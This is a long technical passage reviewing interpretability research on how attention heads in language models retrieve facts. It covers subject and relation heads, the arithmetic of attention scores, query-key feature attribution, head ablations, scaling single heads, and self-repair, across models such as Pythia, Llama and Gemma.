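Popovič and Färber used contributions by head and source token to locate information about the relation. They trained linear probes on what each head writes just before the model names the second entity in a sentence. Each probe had to distinguish five relations after seeing five examples of each, so chance accuracy was 20%. With the heads' whole contributions, the probes' accuracy was 90.3% to 91.1% in three Llama 3 models and 89.7% in Qwen3 4B. With only the part that came from the last subject token, it was about 65% in all four models.

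Most of the information that identifies the relation therefore seems to come from tokens other than the last subject token, as one would expect if some heads read the relation and others the subject. The 65% could mean that heads extract different things from the subject depending on the relation, but it also has less interesting explanations. The subject's type alone often reveals the relation, since a sentence about a bridge is likely to say what it crosses. The prompts also showed the model the full sentence with blanks before the model wrote it out, so the subject's vector could already contain the relation.

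The first test was also easy, and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell to between 67% and 72% when the probes had to distinguish 16 relations. In Llama-3.1 8B, it ranged from 40% for "part of" to 99% for "constellation". The probes don't seem to rely mainly on spotting typical words, because the tokens that most influenced their decisions matched each relation's characteristic vocabulary only weakly (a correlation of about 0.1). But the model may not use the information the probes detect.

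Training experiments suggest that the balance between the types changes as a model learns facts. In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) continued to train GPT-2 Small and Medium on invented biographies and sorted the heads into similar groups, with "mover heads" in place of subject heads. Early in this training, mover heads increased from almost none and the share of relation heads fell, mostly in the middle and deeper layers. The share of mixed heads stayed stable. This may be because a model can learn from the wording alone that the next word should be a city, but can't extract anything about an invented person until it has learned something about them.

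Information about the relation also tends to take effect in earlier layers than information about the subject. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) reports that, in controlled families of prompts, relation information begins to control the output at the final position 10 to 16 tested layers before entity information, a gap of 31% to 44% of the network's depth. In *InversionView*, the steady relation heads are in layers 24 to 33 and the steady subject heads are in layers 29 to 37, which is a similar order but with some overlap. This order would suit selective extraction, because the relation arrives early enough to act as a query, but the additive account allows any order.

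The strongest recent evidence that the relation affects what heads bring over from the subject comes from *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026), which studied four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. It used prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the right answer depends on the year. The year comes before the name, so the subject's tokens can attend to it. Copying the vector at the end of the name from one year's prompt into another's raised the score of the first year's club, lowered that of the second year's club, and changed the scores of the player's other clubs little. What subject heads extract from a name therefore depends on the text before it, so the name alone does not determine the set S.

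Niwa and colleagues then selected the 10% of heads whose attention to the subject changed most with the relation, relative to how much it changed with the year. They removed only what these heads wrote from the last subject token. The model's top answer changed on 52% to 67% of prompts it had answered correctly, compared with 8% to 12% for random heads with contributions of similar size. If subject heads ignored the relation, the heads most sensitive to it should not matter so much more than others.

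This result suggests that the relation can change how much each head writes, and so which of the subject's attributes reach the final position most strongly. It does not show that a single head extracts attributes selectively. Chughtai and colleagues saw this behavior in only a handful of heads in Pythia-2.8B, all for countries. The newer models are larger and their prompts began with five worked examples, and either difference could explain why the relation matters more in them.

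## Why a head attends to the subject and how far the relation decides it

A head can write a subject's attributes only to the extent that it attends to the subject, so attention could select the right attribute. If the heads that write cities attended to "Beats Music" only when the answer should be a city, attention would be nearly enough to pick the answer. This would be one form of the selective extraction that Geva and colleagues proposed, in which the final position acts as a "relation query" to the subject. Most subject heads in Pythia-2.8B don't behave this way, but in the most direct test so far, from November 2026, changing the relation made some heads attend less to the subject and others more.

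### The attention score as a sum

With W_Q and W_K combined into one matrix, the score that a head gives position j before the softmax is

score_j = x_N W_QK x_jᵀ / √d_h, with W_QK = W_Q W_Kᵀ

The score is bilinear, meaning it is linear in the final position's vector x_N when x_j is fixed, and linear in x_j when x_N is fixed. So if we write each vector as a sum of parts, the total score is the sum of the scores for every pair made of one part from each vector.

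Let m be the average of x_N over many recall prompts and r the part that is due to this prompt's relation, so that x_N = m + r. In the same way, write the vector at the last subject token as n + s, where n is the average over many names and s is what sets this subject apart. The score for the subject, leaving out the division by √d_h, is then

m W_QK nᵀ + m W_QK sᵀ + r W_QK nᵀ + r W_QK sᵀ

The term with m and n is the same for every subject and relation, so it is the head's general tendency to attend to names. The term with m and s depends on the subject but not on the relation, so it is a form of key-side gating. Both terms with r depend on the relation, which acts through the query. The one with n raises or lowers attention to all names, and the one with s raises attention for particular matches, such as a question about sport and the name of an athlete.

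Some models also add a learned bias b_Q to the query, which adds b_Q W_Kᵀ x_jᵀ to the score of each position j. Like m, this term makes the head attend more to some positions regardless of what is at the final position. A bias on the key adds the same amount to every position's score, so the softmax cancels it.

In models with rotary position encoding, such as Pythia and Llama, the split into four terms still holds at any fixed distance between the two tokens. However, the same two vectors can get a different score when the tokens are further apart, and a key bias no longer cancels.

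The softmax then turns the scores into attention. Suppose there are two other positions, and both score 0. The subject gets 0.33 of the attention if it also scores 0, e²/(e² + 2) = 0.79 if it scores 2, and 0.96 if it scores 4. Raising the subject's score from 0 to 2 therefore adds about 0.45 to its attention, while raising it from 2 to 4 adds only about 0.18.

The same relation term can matter a lot in one head and little in another. If the head otherwise scores the name at 0, a relation term that adds 2 points more than doubles what the head writes from the subject. If the head already gives names 2 points whatever the relation, the same term increases what it writes by less than a quarter. An attention pattern that barely changes between relations is therefore weak evidence that the score ignores the relation. But the score affects the head's output only through attention, so such a head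 behaves almost as if the relation made no difference.

### Resting positions

A head with nothing to extract must still attend somewhere. Google DeepMind found that when the six most important sports heads in Pythia-2.8B don't attend to the athlete's name, they attend to the start-of-text marker or a newline, which the team calls resting positions. Some heads also attend noticeably to "plays", "sport" or "golf".

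A resting position is useful if the head writes little when it attends there. In one of the models that Ravfogel and colleagues built by hand, the first token's value is zero in the part of the vector that holds the answers, so a head that attends to it adds nothing to them. Trained models are less tidy, and Google DeepMind notes that they often give the first token a vector with an extremely large norm and process it unusually, which makes very short prompts, such as a bare name, hard to study.

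To see what a resting position does to the arithmetic, give one of the two other positions a score of 3:

| Subject's score | Attention if both others score 0 | Attention if one scores 0 and the resting position scores 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

The resting position sets a soft threshold that the subject's score has to exceed before the head writes much. With this threshold, raising the subject's score from 2 to 4 nearly triples the attention to the subject. The relation's influence on what a head extracts therefore depends on both the size of the relation term and how close the head is to its threshold.

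### What the subject contributes

A head's attention can depend heavily on the subject alone, as it does for L22H17, the Pythia-2.8B head that writes "basketball". Chughtai and colleagues ran it on prompts about Michael Jordan's sport, country, language and other attributes, and it attended to his name with very high probability every time. It attended less to the names of athletes in other sports. Google DeepMind found that L22H17 also mattered for some baseball players, and that another head, L19H24, was consistently important only for baseball players.

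The key is the obvious source of this difference, but the query may contribute too. L16H20 writes the athlete's sport at the final position six layers before L22H17 acts, so L22H17's query may already contain "basketball". L16H20 also writes at the last token of the name. The team traced how later heads use that output in their values, but not whether they also use it in their keys.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) give better evidence for gating on the key side. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. Using sparse autoencoders, they found one feature that activates at the end of the name for known entities of all four types, such as "LeBron James", and another that activates for unknown ones,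 such as the invented player "Wilson Brown".

In the 2-billion-parameter model, extraction heads such as L18H5 and L20H3 attended far more to known entities than to unknown ones. This comparison is somewhat circular, because the researchers selected heads whose outputs restored the answer when moved from a known entity's prompt to an unknown entity's. But they also found that adding the "unknown" feature's direction to the last token of a known name reduced the heads' attention to it, and adding the "known" direction increased it. They saw similar effects in the upper layers of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, though the "unknown" directions had subtler effects in the 9B model.

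The intervention doesn't completely isolate the key, because it changes the whole vector at the name, including the values that the heads read, and earlier heads could carry some of the change to the final position. Still, an effect through the key is the simplest explanation. It would make sense for a head to attend to a name when there is something to extract from it, and doing so requires no information about the relation.

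### Whether the relation works as a query

The main evidence for the "relation query" interpretation is the order in which the relation and the subject reach the final position. In GPT-2 XL, blocking the relation words also reduces extraction about as much as blocking the subject does. This would happen if the relation determined where the heads attend, but it would also happen if relation heads simply promoted answers of the right kind, because blocking their input would remove that contribution too.

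Wang, Whyte and Xu (2024), in *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, came closer by moving the relation from one prompt to another. For example, the first prompt might ask for the capital of France and the second for the currency of Japan. They replaced the vectors at the final position of the second prompt, from the first layer up to some chosen layer, with those from the first prompt. The model should then answer "Tokyo" if only the relation moves across, or "Paris" if information about France moves too.

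The experiment covered ten relations. When the last replaced layer was between 9 and 17 (of 32), the model gave the new attribute of the original subject in 82% to 91% of cases, and the first prompt's answer in less than 9%. When the last replaced layer was between 18 and 32, the model gave the first prompt's answer in 87% to 98% of cases. So by the middle layers the final position holds a representation of the relation that works with other subjects. Later heads could still attend to the second prompt's own relation words, but those words rarely determined the answer. For most relations, the transplanted representation worked even when the prompt contained only a subject.

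This is good evidence that the relation is at the final position when extraction begins, but it doesn't show what the relation does there. The transplanted vectors feed the queries of later heads, but they also feed the MLPs and may include what relation heads have already written. If those heads have raised the scores of capitals in general, and later heads add everything they can extract about Japan, the additive account also predicts "Tokyo".

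Chughtai and colleagues found that, on prompts about Michael Jordan, some subject heads varied in how much they attended to his name, but they could not interpret the variation. L17H2, one of the few country heads whose attention follows the relation, attended more when the requested attribute was a country or a city. The key at the name is the same in all these prompts, so only the query can explain the difference. The researchers judged this mechanism relatively unimportant. That seems fair for Pythia-2.8B, though they plotted attention for only one athlete and nobody altered the attention to see whether the answer changed.

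Niwa and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They replaced the relation with another of the same length, for example "played for" with "was attending", and left everything before it unchanged. In each layer, they measured how the heads divided up the attention from the final position to the last subject token. If α_h is the attention that head h pays to that token, its share is

π_h = α_h / Σ_k α_k

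where the sum runs over all heads in the layer. The distance between two prompts is half the sum of the absolute differences in these shares, so 0 means the same division and 1 means that entirely different heads attend. If one head's attention drops from 0.6 to 0.2 while another's rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and there are no other heads, the distance is 0.5.

At every layer of all four models, changing the relation moved attention between heads more than changing the year in the prompt did. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the relation, because replacing "played for" with "was attending" also changes the final token, and so the starting vector from which the query is built. A paraphrase of the original relation would have been a useful second control.

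Removing the subject's contribution to the output of the most relation-sensitive heads changed more than half of the models' correct answers. Doing the same to the heads most sensitive to the year changed only 2% to 5%. Niwa and colleagues chose the heads on one set of facts and tested them on another, which rules out simple overfitting. They drew random control heads from the same layers and matched the size of their contributions as closely as possible. But if the selected heads were the largest contributors in a layer, the control heads' contributions would all have been smaller.

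The removal also took away what these heads read from the subject regardless of the relation. A head could matter because it always writes a great deal from the subject, even if its attention also varies with the relation. To separate these effects, one could leave the heads in place and give them the attention they have under a different relation. If the answer then changed to suit that relation, the attention would be selecting the attribute.

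The results of *Beyond Importance* (2026) suggest less dependence on the relation. The paper measures how sensitive a model's output is to swapping a component's activity between two prompts. For late attention, the sensitivity fell from 0.067 to 0.014 when the prompts had the same subject, but changed little when they had the same relation. The paper concludes that late attention mainly retrieves information about the subject. If the relation strongly changed what late attention retrieved, swaps between prompts with the same subject should still have affected the output. Sensitivity to the relation appeared in the first MLP layer at the final token, for instance between "is a citizen of" and "performs". Because this layer is so early in the model, the sensitivity may partly reflect the difference between the words "of" and "performs".

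These findings are easier to reconcile if the relation adjusts how much each head reads without switching many heads fully on or off. A theoretical construction by Ravfogel and colleagues shows that switching would be enough in principle. In their model, each relation has a binary code, and the relation token first collects all of the subject's answers, each in its own slot. Each layer then uses two heads to check one bit of the code. The bit determines which head attends to the relation token, while the other attends to the first token and is inactive. The layer then clears the slots of all relations whose codes differ at that bit. With sixteen relations, the codes have four bits, so four layers leave one answer. Each head's output-value map is fixed, but the relation decides which head is active. Researchers designed these weights by hand, so the construction doesn't show that training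 produces this mechanism.

### Breaking a score into features

An attention pattern shows that L17H2 attends more to Michael Jordan when the prompt asks for a country, but not which parts of the two vectors are responsible. In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, described a way to find out, which they call QK attribution. They train sparse autoencoders on the residual stream and use them to write both vectors as sums of features:

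x_N = Σ_i a_i f_i + bias + error

x_j = Σ_k c_k g_k + bias + error

Here a_i is how active feature i is at the final position and f_i is its direction, while c_k and g_k are the same for position j. Multiplying out the score gives one term for each pair,

a_i c_k (f_i W_QK g_kᵀ)

along with terms for the biases and errors. The terms add up to the full score, so researchers can rank the pairs by size and see what drives it.

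For an invented head on the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", the largest terms might be:

| At the final position | At "Jordan" | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | A person's name | 1.5 |
| Bias | Athlete | 0.5 |
| Asks for a country | American | 2.0 |

The first row is a standing preference for names, the second is gating by the subject, and the third is the relation's contribution. Their total of 4 gives the subject an attention weight of 0.96 when two other positions score 0. If the relation is changed to a sport and the third row disappears, the score halves to 2, but attention falls only to 0.79. An attention plot would show this head attending strongly to the subject in both cases.

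Kamath and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and found examples of all three causes. In "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary", some heads attend back to "Sue" for several reasons. "Mary" at the final position matches a feature for the token after "Mary", and features for the name of an aunt or uncle match each other. The query bias also interacts with general name features, which suggests these heads tend to attend to names in any context.

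The example closest to a relation query is a French prompt that asks for the opposite of "petit" (small), to which the model answers "grand" (large). A limited group of heads turns "small" features into "large" features. Their attention scores depend on "opposite" features on the query side and, to a lesser degree, on "adjective" features on the key side. When the researchers suppressed the "opposite" features on the query side, the model became much less likely to answer "grand" and began to answer "petit" or words with a similar meaning, such as "faible".

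In the terms used for factual recall, "petit" is the subject and "opposite of" is the relation, and the relation determines whether the heads that can write the answer attend to the subject. This result is much like the shift between heads that Niwa and colleagues measured, but this experiment intervenes on the query itself. However, it covers only one prompt about word meaning, and the model mainly has to choose between "small" and "large", whereas a company has many attributes, such as an owner, a headquarters and a founder.

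In a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, by contrast, the heads that pick out option B attend to it because of a "correct answer" feature on the key side. Part of the attention score comes from the query bias, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and they do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Suppressing the "correct answer" feature on option B and adding it to A or C shifted the model's choice. Earlier computation has mostly determined which option to choose by the time these heads act. Something similar could happen in factual recall if the requested attribute became prominent in the subject's vector before extraction, but in a subject-first prompt the relation comes too late to cause that.

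QK attribution explains attention scores but not attention weights. A position can lose attention because another position's score went up, so the cause may be a query-key comparison that nobody examined. Kamath and colleagues can list the terms for every position, including negative ones, but they have no automatic way to find the terms that hold attention back. The autoencoders also leave errors, which in the multiple-choice example hid how the model had worked out which answer was correct.

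### Facts in the query-key weights

Research on factual recall has mostly looked for associations in the output-value weights. The query-key weights can also encode them, because an attention score can depend on whether two particular things belong together.

Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether a banana is yellow. They found that certain heads, which they call concordance heads, attend from the colour back to "banana" when the colour is right, while discordance heads do so when it is wrong. Pairing "yellow" with "banana" raises the attention score in concordance heads and lowers it in discordance heads, and pairing "red" with "banana" has the opposite effect. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in these heads' queries moved attention from the concordance heads to the discordance heads and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers found no clear sign that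 the model first recalls the banana's colour and then compares it with the one in the prompt.

In *HeadVis* (May 2026), Luger, Kamath and colleagues described a head in the same model that links countries and cities. They wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities and then state that all of them are in a certain country, although one is not. In 98% of the sentences, the country's token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. By chance, this would happen about 20% of the time.

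The foreign city might have stood out because it didn't fit with the four others. To rule this out, the researchers took queries from short prompts that each named one country and keys from prompts that each named one city. They subtracted the average query from each query and the average key from each key, then measured the cosine similarity between them, which ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. The mean similarity was −0.47 between a country and its own cities and +0.01 between a country and cities elsewhere. No prompt contained both a country and a city, so the link must come from the vectors and the head's weights rather than from the list.

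In the residual stream, before the head's weights apply, a country and its own cities had a similarity of +0.17. Since the vectors for "France" and "Lyon" already have something in common, the head may not need to store which cities are in France. It may only need a general rule that reverses the sign of whatever the two vectors share, just as a head can write "basketball" for any athlete without storing who plays it. Similarly, Kamath and colleagues report that the eigenvalues of W_QK tend to be positive in concordance heads and negative in discordance heads, as one would expect if the heads measure general agreement or disagreement between two vectors.

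On ordinary text, the country-city head is harder to interpret, and Luger and colleagues think they have explained only part of what it does with places. In one document about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and written Zambian features at "a". The country-city head's key then picked up these features. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell to 0.08. The median across 51 other African countries was 0.27.

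This is called K-composition, in which an earlier head's output becomes part of a later head's key. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* distinguishes it from Q-composition, where the output enters the query, and V-composition, where it enters the value. All three could occur in factual recall. A relation query involves Q-composition if earlier heads bring the relation to the final position. Google DeepMind found V-composition in later sports heads, which read L16H20's output at the name. K-composition could explain why a head attends to a relation word such as "sport", if an earlier head has written something about the athlete there.

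The banana prompt and the country-city sentences differ from standard recall because both things being compared are already in the text. When a model completes "Beats Music is owned by", "Apple" is not in the prompt, so the heads cannot attend to it. The query-key weights can match the request with the subject, but the answer has to come from what the heads write or from the layers after them.

Research on learning from examples in the prompt has gone further in separating the two sides. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studies a task in which the model sees labeled sentences and must label a new one. About twenty heads in the middle layers copy each sentence's class to its label token, where it serves as a key. About ninety heads in the upper layers then attend to the labels whose keys match the new sentence's class, and copy them. Swapping the labels changes the answer through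 the values, while swapping the sentences changes it through the keys. The study also takes the outputs of the two heads that supply the query from a prompt of the other class and substitutes them into the original run. It can hold later attention outputs fixed to see which route the effect takes. An equivalent test for factual recall would change the relation only in the subject heads' queries and leave the relation heads' contributions and the MLPs unchanged.

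## How much of correct recall a few heads account for

How much of correct recall a few heads account for depends on how it is measured, so the results below don't contradict each other. According to Chughtai and colleagues, subject heads in Pythia-2.8B supply 18% of the right answer's score. Cutting these heads off from the final scores raises the loss by only 17% for sports but by 250% for countries. When Elhelo and Geva disabled 75 of the 1,440 heads in Pythia 12B, its accuracy on capital cities fell from 97% to zero.

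### Four measures in an invented model

Researchers can measure how much of the answer's score a group of heads contributes, how much worse the model performs without those heads, how well it performs with only those heads, or how much the answer changes when their output is scaled up or down.

An invented model shows how much these can differ. Its vocabulary is "France", 50 other countries and 50,000 other words, and it is asked which country the Eiffel Tower is in. The subject heads add 6 points to "France" and nothing to any other word. The relation heads add 12 points to every country. "France" therefore scores 18, the other countries 12 and all other words 0, which gives "France" a probability of 89%.

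| Measure | Subject heads | Relation heads |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the score for "France" | 33% | 67% |
| Probability of "France" without them | 2% | 0.8% |
| Probability of "France" with only them | 0.8% | 2% |
| Probability of "France" if their output doubles | over 99.9% | 89% |

Removing either group of heads ruins the answer, so the damage from separate removals can add up to much more than 100%. The relation heads supply two thirds of the score, but doubling their output doesn't help, because it raises every country's score equally.

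The result also depends on which answers are compared. With only the subject heads, "France" has a probability below 1% over the whole vocabulary but 89% among countries. Similarly, L16H20 could pick the right sport out of three for 98% of athletes without supplying most of that sport's score.

### Shares of the answer's score

Chughtai and colleagues added up the direct contributions to the correct answer's score across their whole dataset. Subject heads supplied 18% of the total, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%, so attention heads together supplied about 70%.

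The heads could read anywhere from about 18% to about 45% of the score from the subject. These shares don't give an exact figure because mixed heads read from both the subject and the relation.

The researchers also looked at the ten heads that contributed most on each prompt. Of these, 37% were subject heads, 33% relation heads and 30% mixed heads. Subject heads are thus the most common type in the top ten but contribute the smallest share of the score. If the top ten account for most of the heads' total contribution, a typical mixed head contributes nearly twice as much as a typical subject head.

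The calculation leaves out several components that lower the answer's score. Suppose the helpful components add 20 points and the suppressive ones subtract 5, for a final score of 15. A group that adds 3.6 points would supply 18% of the helpful total but 24% of the final score. The published shares add up to 99%, so they are probably shares of the included components' total.

Elhelo and Geva found 19 heads in GPT-2 XL whose weights suppress a country's capital when the head attends to the country's name. For 72% of countries, the correct capital is among the ten tokens that the strongest of these heads suppresses most.

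A component's share of a readout can also be a poor guide to its effect on the answer. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, studied how models work out an unstated fact about a text, such as its language, and then use it, mainly in Qwen3.6-27B. Three components changed a vocabulary-based readout of that fact by amounts within 12% of one another, but their effects on the model's answer differed by a factor of 7.4. The same caution applies to shares of the logit, although the task isn't factual recall and the readout isn't direct logit attribution.

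### Cutting the direct paths

To measure necessity, Chughtai and colleagues cut the direct path from each group of components to the final scores. Later components still received everything the group had written. These are the increases in loss for five of the relations:

| Relation | Loss before | Subject heads cut | Relation heads cut | Mixed heads cut | MLPs cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays the sport of | 0.68 | +17% | +254% | +346% | +483% |
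| Is in the country of | 0.51 | +250% | +710% | +375% | +207% |
| Is a product by the company of | 0.75 | +112% | +578% | +146% | +249% |
| Is a professor at the university of | 0.62 | +128% | +503% | +79% | +714% |
| Has the primary macronutrient of | 1.60 | +191% | +11% | +69% | +189% |

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer. Assuming natural logarithms, the usual choice, a loss of 0.68 corresponds to a typical probability of 51%. For sports, cutting the subject heads lowers this probability to 45%, while cutting the MLPs lowers it to 2%.

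Percentage increases in loss are misleading when compared between rows, because the starting losses differ. Cutting the subject heads raises the loss by 250% for countries and 191% for macronutrients, but the typical probability falls by a larger factor for macronutrients. It drops from 20% to about 1%, a factor of 21, while for countries it drops from 60% to 17%, a factor of less than 4.

The subject heads matter little for sports, even though one of them identifies the sport well, partly because of how the heads are grouped. Only two of the ten largest contributors for sports are subject heads, and seven are mixed heads, which also read the athlete's name. Cutting the subject heads therefore leaves much of the information from the name in place. It also leaves L16H20's indirect influence intact, since later heads can still read what it wrote at the name and pass it on.

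Replacing the outputs of the top five relation heads with their outputs for a different athlete did not hurt performance on sports prompts on average, but cutting the direct path from relation heads raised the loss by 254%. The replacement outputs still support sports in general. Cutting the path removes that support, so words that aren't sports can compete with the answer. The measured effect of removing a head's output therefore depends on what replaces it.

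For company products, the relation closest to "Beats Music is owned by", removing relation heads reduces recall the most. It lowers the typical probability of the right company from 47% to 0.6%, while removing subject heads lowers it to 20%. These figures come from nine products, including Windows 10 and the Wii Balance Board, so the exact sizes of the drops mean little.

### Removing heads selected by their weights

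Elhelo and Geva didn't use the model's behavior to choose which heads to remove. They ranked the heads by relation score, which comes from the weights alone, and set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero at the final position. For comparison, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads, five times over. These are the results for prompts such as "The capital of France is":

| Model | Heads removed | Heads scoring at least 15% | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accuracy with random heads removed |
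|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 38 of 1,200 | 60 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 45 of 1,024 | 26 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Pythia 12B | 75 of 1,440 | 31 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 19 of 1,024 | 5 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 118 of 5,120 | 26 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.85 |

Elhelo and Geva removed heads until accuracy reached zero, no heads with a score above zero remained, or they had removed 150 heads (250 in the 70B model). The number removed is therefore not an estimate of how many heads the task needs. In Pythia 12B, they removed 75 heads, although only 31 met their 15% threshold for implementing the relation. A smaller number of heads may account for most of the drop in accuracy.

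The two Llama models still answered correctly for 22% and 29% of countries after the researchers removed every head with even one correct capital among its top 25 tokens. Those answers must have come from heads whose weights show no sign of the relation, from MLPs, or from information already collected at other positions.

Recall of companies is even harder to attribute to a few heads. Removing every head with a nonzero score for linking products to companies lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1 8B only from 0.54 to 0.51 (12 heads) and that of the 70B model from 0.67 to 0.64 (59 heads). In GPT-2 XL, removing 73 heads cut accuracy from 0.40 to 0.08. So the strong result for capitals doesn't extend to all facts, or at least the weights don't show which heads matter for companies in the Llama models.

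Elhelo and Geva also checked whether the removals damaged other abilities. In Pythia 12B, removing the 75 capital heads barely changed average accuracy on two control tasks, from 0.89 to 0.90, which rules out general damage to the model. However, they allowed a control task only if it shared fewer than 15% of the removed heads, as judged by their scores. The test therefore provides little evidence about closely related facts that may rely on the same heads.

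The random heads are also a fairly weak control. Most heads probably contribute little to any given answer, so a random group will tend to contribute less than one selected for the task. The comparison shows that the selected heads matter more than typical heads, but not that they matter more than other heads that write equally large vectors. Removing random heads can also lower accuracy, as in Pythia 6.9B, where removing 124 of them cut accuracy on comparative adjectives from 0.52 to 0.25.

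Finally, the researchers used the same word pairs to rank the heads and to test the model, with 32 countries for the Pythia models. Overfitting is less likely than if they had chosen the heads by trying out removals, but they could easily have added a test on other countries.

### Removing only what heads read from the subject

Niwa and colleagues used a more careful control and removed less from each head. Silencing a whole head removes the information it carries from every part of the prompt, including the relation and the examples. They subtracted only what a head carried from the last subject token to the final position, and did so for the 10% of heads whose attention to the subject was most sensitive to the relation. In Llama-3.1 8B, that is about 100 heads if all layers are included, which is more than a few.

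They divided the facts into five groups. For each group, they selected heads using the other four, then tested the effect of removing those heads on the group left out. The correct first token, which the model had originally ranked highest, lost that rank on 63% of prompts in Llama, 52% in Qwen2.5-7B, 52% in Ministral-8B and 67% in a DeepSeek model based on Llama.

For the control, they replaced each selected head with one drawn from up to four unselected heads in the same layer whose contributions from the subject were closest in size to its own. They repeated this 20 times per group. The replacement heads changed only 8% to 12% of answers, so the number of heads, their layers and the rough size of their contributions can't explain most of the effect.

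The control heads match the selected heads in the size of the vectors they write, but not in the direction. A control head could write an equally large vector that has nothing to do with the answer, so the comparison doesn't show that the selected heads matter because they are sensitive to the relation.

Between a third and a half of the answers remained correct. Other heads still read from the subject, and the prompts also stated a year, which the final position could read directly.

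### Keeping only part of the model

Removing heads shows whether a model needs them, but not whether they can produce the answer alone. Chughtai and colleagues conclude that each of their four mechanisms is insufficient on its own, but they infer this mainly from how much removing the others harms performance. The 98% accuracy of L16H20 is closer to a direct test of sufficiency, although the choice was among only three sports.

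Niwa and colleagues ran this kind of test on routes through the model instead of on heads. On prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", they blocked every later position from attending to the year, then restored the connection for the subject's tokens, the final position, or both. They measured how much each restoration raised the correct club's score relative to that of a club from another year.

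With both routes open, the models recovered 69% to 90% of the year's normal effect. The gains from opening each route alone added up to within 5% of the combined gain in three models and fell 7% short of it in the DeepSeek model. Both routes helped when opened alone on 73% to 82% of the prompts where at least one route helped.

The balance depended on the relation. The route through the subject supplied 64% to 75% of the two gains for a person's official position, 20% to 46% for a player's team, and 14% to 34% for "owned by", though the last range comes from three models and few examples. These figures measure the effect of the year, not recall as a whole, but they show that averaging a share over many relations can hide large differences.

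### Scaling a single head

Scaling the output of a single head can have a large influence on a model's answer. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave models a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the capital of Poland. The model could answer with the city it had memorized, Warsaw, or the city in the prompt, London.

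They compared how strongly each head's output favored one city over the other, using 100 prompts that Pythia-1.4B had answered from memory and 100 that it had answered from the prompt. They then multiplied the value vectors of promising heads by a factor. A factor of 1 leaves the head unchanged, 0 removes its output, and a negative factor reverses the direction of its output.

The best results came from multiplying head 7 of layer 15 by −0.7. Over the full set of 62,992 prompts, the share of memorized answers fell from 43% to 4%, and the share of answers from the prompt rose from 26% to 86.2%.

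This doesn't mean that one head accounts for nine tenths of the memorized answers. At a factor of −0.7, the head suppresses "Warsaw" instead of supporting it, so the effect is larger than that of losing the head's normal contribution, unless the answer had already flipped by the time the factor reached zero.

The change in wording also suggests that more than recall was involved. The intervention raised the share of answers beginning "The capital of [country] is" from about 13% to 91%. Where the model had often just repeated the country's name, it now repeated the false sentence from the prompt. Yu and colleagues suggest that turning the head down made the model pay more attention to the prompt and copy from it, which would explain why answers naming neither city became much rarer.

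Scaling the same head up was much less effective, raising the share of memorized answers only from 43% to about 50%. Yu and colleagues suspect that attention alone may not be enough, given the role of MLPs in storing facts. Another possible reason is that the head promotes place names in general. The researchers decomposed its output-value matrix into its main output directions, and many corresponded to places, such as Italy with Naples or Greece with Athens. Scaling up such a head could promote "London" as well as "Warsaw".

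In another sample of prompts, the researchers found that head 11 of layer 11 had a similar effect, although its output directions were harder to interpret. If either head alone can switch most answers, their effects add up to more than 100% and can't be shares of a fixed total.

Some of the heads found this way also appear in other studies. In Pythia-2.8B, Yu and colleagues chose L17H17, which Chughtai and colleagues list as a subject head for countries. In GPT-2 XL, they chose L35H19, one of the heads that Huang and colleagues found to carry subject information on some prompts and relation information on others. So the method seems to find heads that take part in recall, even if scaling exaggerates their normal role.

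These heads influence only certain facts. When Yu and colleagues applied the same heads and factors to CounterFact, which covers many kinds of facts, the models gave fewer memorized answers, fewer answers from the prompt, and more invalid answers. The head in Pythia-1.4B is better described as a geography head than as a switch between memory and context.

### Self-repair

Removing a head changes what later components receive, so they may change what they write:

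total effect = direct effect + effect through later components

Suppose a head adds 2 points to the score for "Apple", and when researchers remove it, a later head adds 1.5 points more than usual. The score falls by only 0.5. Cutting only the first head's direct path to the score would lower it by the full 2 points, because the later head would still receive the first head's original output and would add no more than usual.

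This is self-repair, also called the hydra effect after a 2023 paper by McGrath and colleagues. Citing that paper, Chughtai and colleagues cut only direct paths because self-repair had been a problem for simpler removals in factual recall.

When a head is removed, the rest of the model can compensate without a dedicated backup system. A later head may attend to the subject more when the answer is missing from the final position. A suppressive head that responds to "Apple" may suppress it less when an earlier head hasn't written it. Normalisation can also contribute, because removing a large vector often makes the divisor smaller, which magnifies what remains.

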